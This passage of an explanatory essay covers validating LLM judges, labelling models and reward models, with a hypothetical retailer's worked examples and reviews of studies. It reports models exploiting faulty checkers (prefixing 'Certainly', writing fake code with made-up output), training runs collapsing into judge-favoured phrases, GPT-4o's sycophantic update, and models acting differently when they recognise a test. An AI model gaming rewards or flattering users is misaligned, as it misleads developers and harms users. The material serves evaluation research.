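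In tests of nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, judges selected with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gives examples with eight judges. On toxicity, the best judge ranked seventh when judges were compared against forced choices, and the judge that ranked first performed 30% worse than the best one. On the fluency of summaries, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

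For these figures, the researchers had to assume how often a person who chose one verdict would also have accepted the other, because they had only forced choices from people. They tried the range of values they had measured in the models. The results therefore show how badly forced choices could mislead a firm, but the actual effect depends on the rate among people, which nobody has measured for these tasks.

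Someone who wants strict validation can remove the ambiguity where possible. The retailer could add a rule about postage, or a third verdict for answers that could go either way. Where ambiguity remains, it should collect response sets and report the spread. If it already has forced choices, it can ask staff for both a forced choice and a response set on a small subset of answers. In the experiments, 100 answers labelled both ways were enough to choose judges almost as well as full response sets did. Selecting every reasonable verdict may take raters more effort, however.

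*MEQA*, a framework for assessing benchmarks, gives high marks for having evaluators discuss serious disagreements or for publishing the distribution of their ratings (*MEQA*, 2025). Discussion suits a dispute that the returns policy can settle. Publishing the distribution is better for a question of taste, such as whether a reply is friendly enough, because pressing staff to agree would create a false consensus.

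The rating scale also affects the reference. When Li and colleagues had the same people and models score the same items on three scales, the people's average scores agreed best with the models' on a scale of 0 to 5 and worst on 0 to 10. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the difference didn't come from having too few points. A firm should therefore be wary of comparing agreement figures from different scales.

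### Marks that are wrong

Some disagreements are just mistakes. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessing chatbots' answers sometimes valued length and apparent effort above factual accuracy. Over two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that biases like these make human annotation unreliable as a gold standard, and cites earlier work in which people were sometimes more biased than the models.

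Trying to remove a bias from the labels can also introduce the opposite one. RewardBench limits the length of its preferred answers so that a judge can't succeed by always choosing the longer one. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge could do better than chance by always choosing the shorter one.

Careful raters' mistakes can make a good judge look poor when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 940 of 1,000 answers are correct, and raters pass 98% of the correct answers and fail 90% of the wrong ones. They fail 54 wrong answers and about 19 correct ones. A judge with a true sensitivity of 95% and a true specificity of 90% would fail about 49 of those 54 wrong answers and one of the 19 correct ones. Its measured specificity would be 68%, because it failed only 50 of the 73 answers the raters failed. About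 18 of the 23 answers it appeared to miss would be correct answers that the raters had failed by mistake.

Choi and colleagues show how to correct for this if the firm knows its staff's error rates. Let $a$ be the share of all answers that are correct and that the judge passes, and $b$ the share that are wrong and that the judge passes. The firm can observe how often staff pass or fail the answers that the judge passed:

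$$0.98a + 0.10b = 0.8757 \qquad\text{(staff pass)}$$
$$0.02a + 0.90b = 0.0233 \qquad\text{(staff fail)}$$

Solving these gives $b$ = 0.006. The staff's overall pass rate, corrected in the same way, implies that 6% of answers are wrong. The judge therefore passes a tenth of the wrong answers, which recovers its true specificity of 90%.

The correction assumes the judge and the staff make mistakes independently. If a friendly tone led both to pass the same six wrong answers, the correction would put the judge's specificity at about 100%. The firm also has to estimate its staff's error rates, so a senior reviewer would need to re-mark a random sample large enough to include plenty of wrong answers.

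### Criteria that change during marking

People often don't know exactly what they want from a model until they have read some of its outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build graders for a model that was meant to pick out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. The practitioners gave outputs a thumbs up or down, and software called EvalGen searched for automatic checks that matched their grades.

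Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One of them twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

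Practitioners could also share a written criterion but interpret it differently. All of them had a rule against hashtags in the output. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out Nike entirely, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which matched only the second person's grades.

Nine people doing a short task can't show how common drift is among trained raters with a detailed marking scheme. But even a small amount of drift could matter to the retailer. Suppose its staff begin by failing any answer that omits postage, then decide partway through that postage doesn't matter for returns in a shop. If five of their 12 fails came from applying the old rule to shop returns, a judge that followed the new rule perfectly would fail only seven of those 12 answers and have a measured specificity of 58%.

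A strict validator wants the criteria settled before anyone labels the answers, partly so that the firm can't adjust them to suit its judge. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely without labelling some answers first. A pilot can meet both needs if staff label perhaps 50 answers, discuss the difficult ones and revise the criteria, then use the final version to label 200 new answers. If they still change a criterion partway through those 200, they relabel the earlier ones.

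Some evidence suggests that a better definition helps. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, reviewers who used a refined marking scheme reached agreement of 0.75, compared with 0.32 in earlier work with the original criteria. The two datasets differed in size, so the scheme may not explain the whole gap. Chen and colleagues divided exaggerated scientific claims into those that cover too many situations and those that sound too certain. Judges were about 12 percentage points better at noticing the first kind of edit, a difference that a single label for exaggeration would have hidden.

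Raters' standards can also change between sessions. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate the same control ideas in two waves, then subtracted each person's change on those ideas from their second-wave ratings of AI-generated ones. The retailer could mix 50 old answers into each session. If staff passed 47 of them last time and pass 44 now, a six-percentage-point fall in the new assistant's score may just reflect stricter marking.

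*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) favours adding criteria, such as a rule against answers that list far too much, as new weaknesses appear. A fixed scheme would not penalise a fault nobody had anticipated. But a firm that updates its scheme this way can't compare this month's score with last month's unless it marks some of the same answers under both versions.

### Answers that raters can't check

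Scoring judges against human marks can penalise the best judge when the work is too difficult for the raters. Suppose 600 of 1,000 mathematical proofs are right and 400 contain an error. The raters pass all the right proofs but notice only half of the errors. A perfect judge would fail 200 proofs that the raters passed, so its measured agreement would be 80% and its measured sensitivity (the share of proofs passed by the raters that it also passes) would be 75%. A judge that missed exactly the same errors as the raters would score 100% on both. The alternative annotator test wouldn't help, because it also uses the raters' marks as its reference.

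The obvious remedy is to use better raters and give them more time. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, tested its annotators before they started and used panels of experts for criteria that needed specialist knowledge. A firm that can't afford this for every answer could have an expert spend an hour on each of 50 answers that someone has already marked quickly. If the expert overturns ten of the quick marks, the error rate of quick marking is probably between 11% and 33%.

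For mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, although somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. A successful check gives the developer a certainly correct answer for measuring a judge's sensitivity. It is less useful for measuring specificity, because a failed attempt to formalise a proof doesn't show that the proof is wrong. The developer could instead alter a theorem, use the proof assistant to confirm that the altered version is false, and ask models to prove it. Every "proof" they produce must contain an error, so the developer can label it as wrong without finding the error.

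Tests do a similar job for long programs, but they can be wrong too, as the SWE-bench Verified tests that rejected correct repairs showed.

Planted errors make rating easier because raters only have to compare two versions that differ in one place. Chen and colleagues set a minimum of 0.75 for agreement between raters on their edited scientific claims. They also used separate families of models to write the edits, verify them and act as judges, so that no model tested its own family's work.

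A developer can also test a judge by keeping the answer the same and reversing the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how judges use rubrics, did this for 1,000 medical conversations. An answer that meets a criterion should fail the opposite one, so the verdict should always change. It changed for only 16.8% of the pairs with answers from Google's Gemma and 32.2% of those with answers from Meta's Llama. Some of the reversed criteria may not have been exact opposites, because a small model wrote them and the researchers' manual check was only qualitative. Even so, the test needs no expert opinion on the medical answers, and a judge that keeps its verdict this often is probably giving too little weight to the criteria.

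### Checking against what happened

Ideally, a validator would compare the judge with real outcomes. Wang and colleagues came close in their study of merchant risk. Five models each sorted 15 kinds of merchant, from grocery stores to casinos, into five levels of risk, and industry experts and the judges scored the models' explanations. The researchers then compared the models' risk levels with worldwide payment data for 2021 to 2024, using a combined measure of fraud, disputed charges, refunds and similar problems.

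| Model | Experts' score (out of 10) | Rank correlation with payment data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.88 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 0.49 |

The experts' ranking matched the payment data on the best and worst models, but the experts ranked GPT-5.1 second and it came fourth in the data. Wang and colleagues take the overall match as confirmation that their scores capture real quality. That seems too strong, since two random rankings of five models would match at least this well about 12% of the time. The disagreement over GPT-5.1 is also weak evidence against the experts. Each model's correlation is based on only 15 kinds of merchant, so GPT-5.1's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

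The payment data are also only an indirect test of the judges. They show whether a model assigned merchants the right risk levels, whereas the judges scored how well it explained its choices. A model could assign the right risk levels and explain them badly. To validate the judges directly, the researchers would need many more sets of explanations, to check whether those a judge scored highly came with more accurate risk levels.

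The retailer could run a more direct test once its assistant is live. The judge would grade 10,000 real answers, and the retailer would count how many customers got in touch again within a week. If 5% did so after an answer the judge passed and 15% after one it failed, the verdicts would predict repeat contact, which the retailer cares about, regardless of what its staff thought of the answers. But if the assistant wrongly told a customer that they had 60 days to return their headphones, the customer might not discover the mistake until day 45, long after the retailer had counted the answer as a success.

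## Whether models that label training data need stricter checks than judges

The main argument for a stricter standard is that a labelling model's mistakes are harder to undo than a judge's. If the retailer's judge is wrong, the firm can discard the score and have staff mark the answers, but if its labelling model is wrong, the next assistant is trained on the mistakes, and the firm must relabel 50,000 transcripts and train again to fix them. For a similar reason, aviation engineers demand more of tools that can insert errors than of tools that can only miss them.

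Supporters of a looser standard reply that training averages over thousands of examples, so scattered mistakes mostly cancel out, and that the firm tests the finished assistant anyway. How much averaging helps depends more on whether the labelling model's mistakes follow a pattern than on how many it makes.

### Scattered errors and patterned errors

Suppose the retailer trains a model on 10,000 questions about whether a customer can return an item, and 1,000 of the yes-or-no labels are wrong. Sale items account for 1,000 of the questions. Assume for simplicity that the model learns whichever label is more common for each kind of item.

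| | Wrong labels overall | Wrong on sale items | Wrong on other items | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scattered errors** | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| **Patterned errors** | 10% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

A validator who only measured the labels' accuracy would get 90% in both cases.

Scattered errors also do limited damage in reinforcement learning, where a grader's scores reward the model's own answers. If a grader passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones at random, right answers still earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The difference, 0.7, is again Youden's J. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in theory the model learns at a speed proportional to J, and that in practice random errors mostly slow learning.

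Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that training can tolerate some verifier errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs, and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts at the same problem. Reversing 20% of the groups left the model's score within a point of the 89% it reached with correct results, although the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly three points. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more harm, and lowered the score by about four points when only 10% were reversed.

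They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The trained model's best score was 87% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90% using the real tests. These were single runs, and the smaller verifier's errors may have been more frequent as well as more systematic. Still, a firm shouldn't assume that training will tolerate a weak labelling model's errors just because it tolerates random ones.

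*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes some of the evidence that training tolerates wrong labels. An earlier study had reported that a model trained on entirely wrong maths answers did nearly as well as one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were correct. When they removed these and trained on the rest, accuracy was about 9% lower than with correct answers, and no better than when they rewarded the model just for putting its answer in a box. The wrong answers came from the same model they were training, so the labels reinforced mistakes it already tended to make. A labelling model that shares the main model's errors could reinforce them in the same way.

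Errors in human labels caused similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and models trained on the uncorrected version were 5–12% less accurate.

### Errors that training finds

With a fixed set of labels, the only errors the main model can learn are those already in the data. A reward model is riskier because it scores new answers throughout training. If it overrates some kind of bad answer, training makes such answers more common, even if they were rare at the start.

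In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added faults to a perfect arithmetic checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in one format, the models trained with it learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as usual. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the checker passed anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

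The difference arose because the models could put "Certainly" in front of sound reasoning, but to include "python" they wrote imitation code and made up its output. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict the result, so a checker that rarely made mistakes at first could still ruin the model.

LLM judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe one training run in which 94% of the answers became "Thought Process:", a phrase the judge tended to approve. In another study, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Developers can cause this problem without training a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), software that automatically revised a prompt learned to surround every explanation with keywords the judge favoured. The judge agreed with people on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

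A loophole does little harm if the model never finds it. In one run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the model produced the relevant kind of answer only five times in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the loophole. The paper also gives a useful way to monitor training. Every ten steps, the model answers 100 problems twice, and the researchers count the wrong answers of each kind that the judge accepts. They subtract the count at the start of training, so the judge's original errors aren't mistaken for exploitation. The retailer could do this with questions whose answers it knows, and stop training if the count rises.

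### How far a developer can push a reward model

A reward model can become misleading even without an obvious loophole. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised language models to score highly on them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell.

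The simplest version of their experiment is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. Gao and colleagues found that the true improvement followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones, $\alpha$ is how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, picking the best of 16 answers improves quality by 0.90. The improvement peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. The reward model is the same each time, so whether it is good enough depends partly on how hard the developer optimises against it.

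Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour worked much like stopping training early and didn't measurably raise the peak. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model.

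Developers often choose reward models by benchmark scores, which can be poor predictors of training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse training results. For most questions in its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling.

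Benchmark scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good models. Some of the top scorers did badly because they came from a different line of models than the one being trained. A benchmark can therefore rule out a bad reward model, but a developer has to run a trial with its own model and data to choose among the rest.

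### Traits that pass through labels

Checking each label also can't rule out subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, in which researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, although anyone reading the training data would have found no reference to cats.

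A teacher can also pass on a trait just by choosing between texts that the student wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a student write number sequences and used a judge instructed to love cats to select a preferred and a rejected sequence for each prompt. Training on these choices made the student favour cats, and reversing the choices had the opposite effect. However, the researchers selected the sequences by how much the instruction changed the judge's probabilities, which isolates the trait far more than an ordinary judge's choices would.

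Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, kept the judge's full score and still found transfer in 17 of 48 combinations of model, trait and type of text. The effects were small. In their example, a shift changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, much less than a change of seven percentage points in the student's choices. They also found that judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers could pass undesirable tendencies to a student. They didn't detect transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

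In the case closest to the retailer's, *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a teacher model with a visual preference passed part of it to a student model through numerical labels for an unrelated task. The student's wording also became more like the teacher's. If the retailer's labelling model and assistant start from the same model, the tags could pass on similar traits, even if staff agreed with every tag they checked.

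The effect is often fragile, though. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Changing the instructions at the start of the conversation could also remove most of it. In one set-up, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training. Without the instructions, the rate fell to 13%, close to the original 9%. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from this kind of prompting in only one of four models.

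Useful abilities can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model became better at counting letters after training on answers that a more capable copy of it gave to general instructions, but a student built on a different model gained almost nothing.

A labelling model from a different family than the student therefore seems the safest choice. But Malik and colleagues found that a reward model from the same line as the student trains it better. A developer that keeps a related reward model could try the method in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which limits how far the student moves from its original behaviour early in training. The method substantially reduced the transfer of traits from teachers' text while keeping much of the improvement on the task, but it would need testing with a reward model. For most firms, ordinary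 labelling mistakes are probably a bigger risk than hidden traits.

### Labels used for research

Labels can also mislead people when they aren't used for training. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The researcher samples 1,000 sentences from each party, and the true share is 30% in both samples. A model finds all of these statements, but also wrongly gives the same label to 12% of the other Conservative sentences and 5% of the other Labour ones. Although 94% of the model's labels are correct, the measured shares are 38.4% and 33.5%, which is a statistically significant difference when there is no real one.

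Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling data with models leads to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label data for 37 social-science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the models' labels and human ones. Labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models they tested, showed a significant effect in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show an effect, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Averaging the error rates for the two kinds of hypothesis gives a 31% risk of a wrong conclusion. For the smallest models, the risk was about 50%, barely better than with random labels.

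These models are now old, and some of the "wrong" conclusions were results that shifted only slightly across the threshold for statistical significance. But high accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels scored about 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee reliable conclusions either, which is a reason not to use parity with human raters as the only standard for research labels.

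A researcher could also get almost any result by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result. Baumann and colleagues therefore want researchers to choose the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

Using human labels alone worked better on average than statistically correcting model labels. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false findings was around 10%, compared with 30–38% with model labels alone or a simple mix of the two. Statistical corrections also controlled false findings, but could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with simple mixing. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of error fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

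Model labels can be much safer for other kinds of research, such as Upadhyay and colleagues' search-engine rankings. Each document has one relevance label, which applies to every search system that finds it, so many labelling errors affect the competing systems alike. In the manifesto example, the errors affect one of the groups being compared more than the rest, and collecting more labels from the same model would only make the false finding look more certain.

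### The GPT-4o update

A change to the rewards used in training contributed to a failure that reached the public. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

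OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thought an update had made its model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals that cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

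OpenAI had tested the finished model before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the release tests specifically measured it. The company trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

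By Sunday, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for flattery to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when metrics were good, and to give some volunteers early access to new versions.

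The new signal came from people, so this wasn't a failure of a labelling model. The ratings may have recorded what users liked quite accurately, but OpenAI gave those preferences too much weight, and testing the ratings for accuracy wouldn't have revealed that mistake. OpenAI also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the measures in its trials with users, so the test of the finished model partly repeated the bias in its training.

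### Whether testing the finished model is enough

A firm can make the same mistake with language models if its judge resembles its labelling model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student model on each set. The same three models then judged the students against one another. For Qwen 2.5 students trained by GPT-4o and Gemini, the average bias score was 27.9%. This is roughly the score if each judge gave its own student 64% of the wins and the other judge's student 36%, in which case the judges would disagree about which student was better.

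The bias was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so a shared source doesn't always distort the result. The bias grew with the proportion of training data that came from the related model. These student models learned from whole answers, which carry far more of a model's style than the retailer's one-word tags. But the retailer could have the same problem if its labelling model and judge tend to make the same mistakes.

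Suppose the labelling model and the judge both run on a language model that misreads the rule on sale items, which account for 10% of customers' questions. The labelling model keeps transcripts that give the wrong rule, so the new assistant gets half of the sale-item questions wrong. Its true accuracy falls from 94% to 89%, which is below the release threshold. If the judge marks all of these new errors as correct, the assistant's measured score stays at about 93% and the firm releases it. Testing the finished assistant with this judge would not catch the problem, however many answers the judge marked.

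If staff marked 200 of the new assistant's answers, they would find about ten errors on sale items, enough to notice the pattern. A judge from another model family might also flag these errors, but only if it had the right policy. With an independent test like this, the firm can reasonably check its labelling model no more strictly than its judge. Without one, the labelling model needs a stricter check than the judge, with staff reading kept and rejected transcripts from each topic instead of relying on one overall accuracy figure.

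A reward model needs stricter checks in either case, because training can exploit errors too rare to appear in any sample checked beforehand. The retailer should run a small training trial before the full one, and have staff regularly mark some of the highest-scoring answers. If the reward keeps rising while the staff's marks fall, the retailer should stop training and go back to the last version that staff rated well.

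## Whether a validated judge stays valid as models change

The retailer's 200 marked answers show how well one judge, with one set of instructions, graded one version of the assistant on one month's questions. The measured error rates may no longer hold if the provider changes the judge's underlying model, someone edits the marking scheme, customers start asking about other things, or the assistant improves until its remaining mistakes differ from those that staff marked.

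Little is known about how fast this happens in ordinary use. Norman and colleagues, who ran all 21 of their judges within five weeks, warn that hosted models drift, "sometimes silently", and call for a long-term study. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately changed one thing and compared the results.

### A new model or a new prompt

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had three pairs of consecutive open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. For a firm that kept the top 30% of proposals, moving to the newer judge would have changed 37% of the selection with Qwen, 39% with Gemma and 59% with Mistral. Some of this was noise, since rerunning the same version also changed the selection. Upgrading changed it by 12, 35 and 14 percentage points more than rerunning did, respectively.

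The newer version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each one, so anyone who read a few of the comments would have thought it was working.

Newer judges weren't consistently stricter. Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by nearly three-quarters of a standard deviation. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between consecutive releases of MiniMax's M2 models, and the differences were at most 2.2 percentage points. But two equally accurate judges can pass very different shares of answers, so this finding offers limited reassurance to a firm with a fixed release threshold.

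None of these studies caught a provider changing a model while keeping its name. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) imitated such a change by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of scored answers. Most average scores rose by two to seven points on a 100-point scale. Keeping the model but telling it to mark more strictly had a larger effect, lowering the scores of summaries by 10 to 23 points.

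Rewording a judge's prompt can change its scores even when the meaning stays the same. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased their prompt, the scores from the newer version of Mistral became noticeably more varied, while those from the older version hardly changed. A firm should therefore retest its judge after any edit to the instructions, even one that only tidies the wording.

### New questions

An unchanged judge can also become less accurate when the data it scores changes. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) had judges score 500 turns of e-commerce conversations from 1 to 5 and abruptly changed the mix of conversations after turn 214. In one test, software had repeatedly rewritten the judge's rubric to fit the earlier conversations. After the change, the judge's average error rose from 0.37 points to 0.66, which was 12% higher than the original prompt's error on the same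 turns.

The original prompt's error seems to have fallen after the change, so the new conversations weren't simply harder. The rewritten rubric had probably become too specialised. The retailer runs a similar risk whenever it revises its judge to fix last quarter's mistakes.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found the same problem in models trained to judge. Each judge saw two answers to a maths problem and had to pick the correct one whichever came first. One 24-billion-parameter judge did this for 77% of pairs when it had seen the question in training and 69% when the question was new. Without the training, the same model scored about 41% on both sets, so the new questions were no harder.

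A judge's strictness may not carry over to new questions either. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on another benchmark, MindEval. Correcting the retailer's scores with old error rates could then make them less accurate.

### A main model that outgrows its judge

Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on answers from newer, stronger models to the same questions. The 24-billion-parameter judge, trained on weaker models' answers, fell from 69% to 65%. Training it on the stronger models' answers instead brought it back to 70%. Judges with no special training lost about one to five points. The judges were small by current standards, and the stronger answers came from models that are now old, so the drop may be larger or smaller today.

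A judge seems to have the most trouble with tasks it couldn't have done itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared requests where a model could improve a flawed answer by itself with requests where it needed a user's feedback. As a judge, the model was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on the second group. There is also a statistical limit, since a judge no better than the main model can at most double the value of human labels.

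An older judge can still be useful for comparing newer models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) mostly took its judges from the strongest models of the previous half-year and used them to predict the performance of 16 newer models. Pairwise comparisons predicted performance better than absolute scores, and the choice between these two methods mattered much more than the choice among the three strongest judges.

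*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that a judge used only to detect changes between versions of a model needn't be as capable as the model it grades. The judge's blind spots should cancel out if they are the same for both versions. As evidence, the paper shows that two samples from the same model produce no difference. It acknowledges that the judge will miss any change that falls entirely within its blind spots, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

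I think the cancelling argument is too optimistic when the main model is improving. Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. An assistant that is right 80% of the time will score 84%. Now suppose the next version is also right 80% of the time, but its wrong answers are more plausible and the judge passes 70% of them. It will score 90%. The judge hasn't changed and the assistant is no more accurate, but the firm would see a six-point improvement. Comparing two samples from the same model can't reveal this problem, because both samples contain the same kinds of mistakes.

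### A monitoring routine

A firm can guard against all four kinds of change with a fairly simple routine:

1. Pin the judge to a dated version of its language model, and keep its instructions and settings fixed.
2. Rerun the judge every month on a fixed set of answers that staff have already marked, and again before adopting a new model version or new instructions.
3. Have staff mark a fresh random sample of the assistant's answers each quarter, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
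4. Decide in advance how many disagreements will raise an alarm.
5. Repeat the full validation after an alarm, a new judge model, a major change in policy or products, or a change to the model underneath the assistant.

Pinning lets the firm choose when to upgrade, but Zhang and Yang point out that a pinned version of a hosted model doesn't guarantee frozen weights. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can be sure the weights haven't changed.

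The fixed set should contain plenty of wrong answers. Suppose the retailer's repaired judge grades 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones correctly. A random set of 200 answers would contain only about 12 wrong ones. If the judge's specificity fell from 90% to 50%, it would miss about five more wrong answers, and overall agreement would fall by only 2.4 points. In a set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the same drop would raise the number of missed errors from 10 to 50.

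Because the answers and marks in the fixed set stay the same, only a change in the judge can shift the results. Li uses this to tell whether a falling score comes from the product or the judge. With 200 fixed items, Li's monitor correctly attributed the fall to the stricter prompt in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in every run on summaries. With 50 items, rechecked a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed the fall to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. A fixed set that is too small could therefore lead a firm to withdraw a good assistant.

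The fixed set can't reveal new kinds of questions or mistakes, so the firm also needs the fresh sample. The marks in the fixed set can also go out of date. If the retailer extends its return period, for example, staff must re-mark every affected answer. Where marks depend on judgement, staff should occasionally re-mark some old items because raters' standards can shift, as *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* found.

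When a new version of the judge raises an alarm, the right response depends on what changed. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls before a firm switches versions:

- If more than half the items get the same score, or the judge barely separates good items from flawed ones, don't use it.
- If the order of the items has changed by more than ordinary noise, keep the old judge or rescore everything with the new one.
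- If only the strictness has changed, and more than 10% of items cross the acceptance threshold, recalibrate the scores.

They chose these thresholds partly after seeing their own data, so a firm should treat them as a starting point. The rule about identical scores also doesn't suit a pass-or-fail judge, which always gives at least half the items the same verdict. The retailer should check sensitivity and specificity instead.

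Recalibration may only partly solve the problem. In a larger set of proposals, 33% fell on different sides of the threshold under GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Recalibrating on the test items reduced this to 19%.

### How many items are enough

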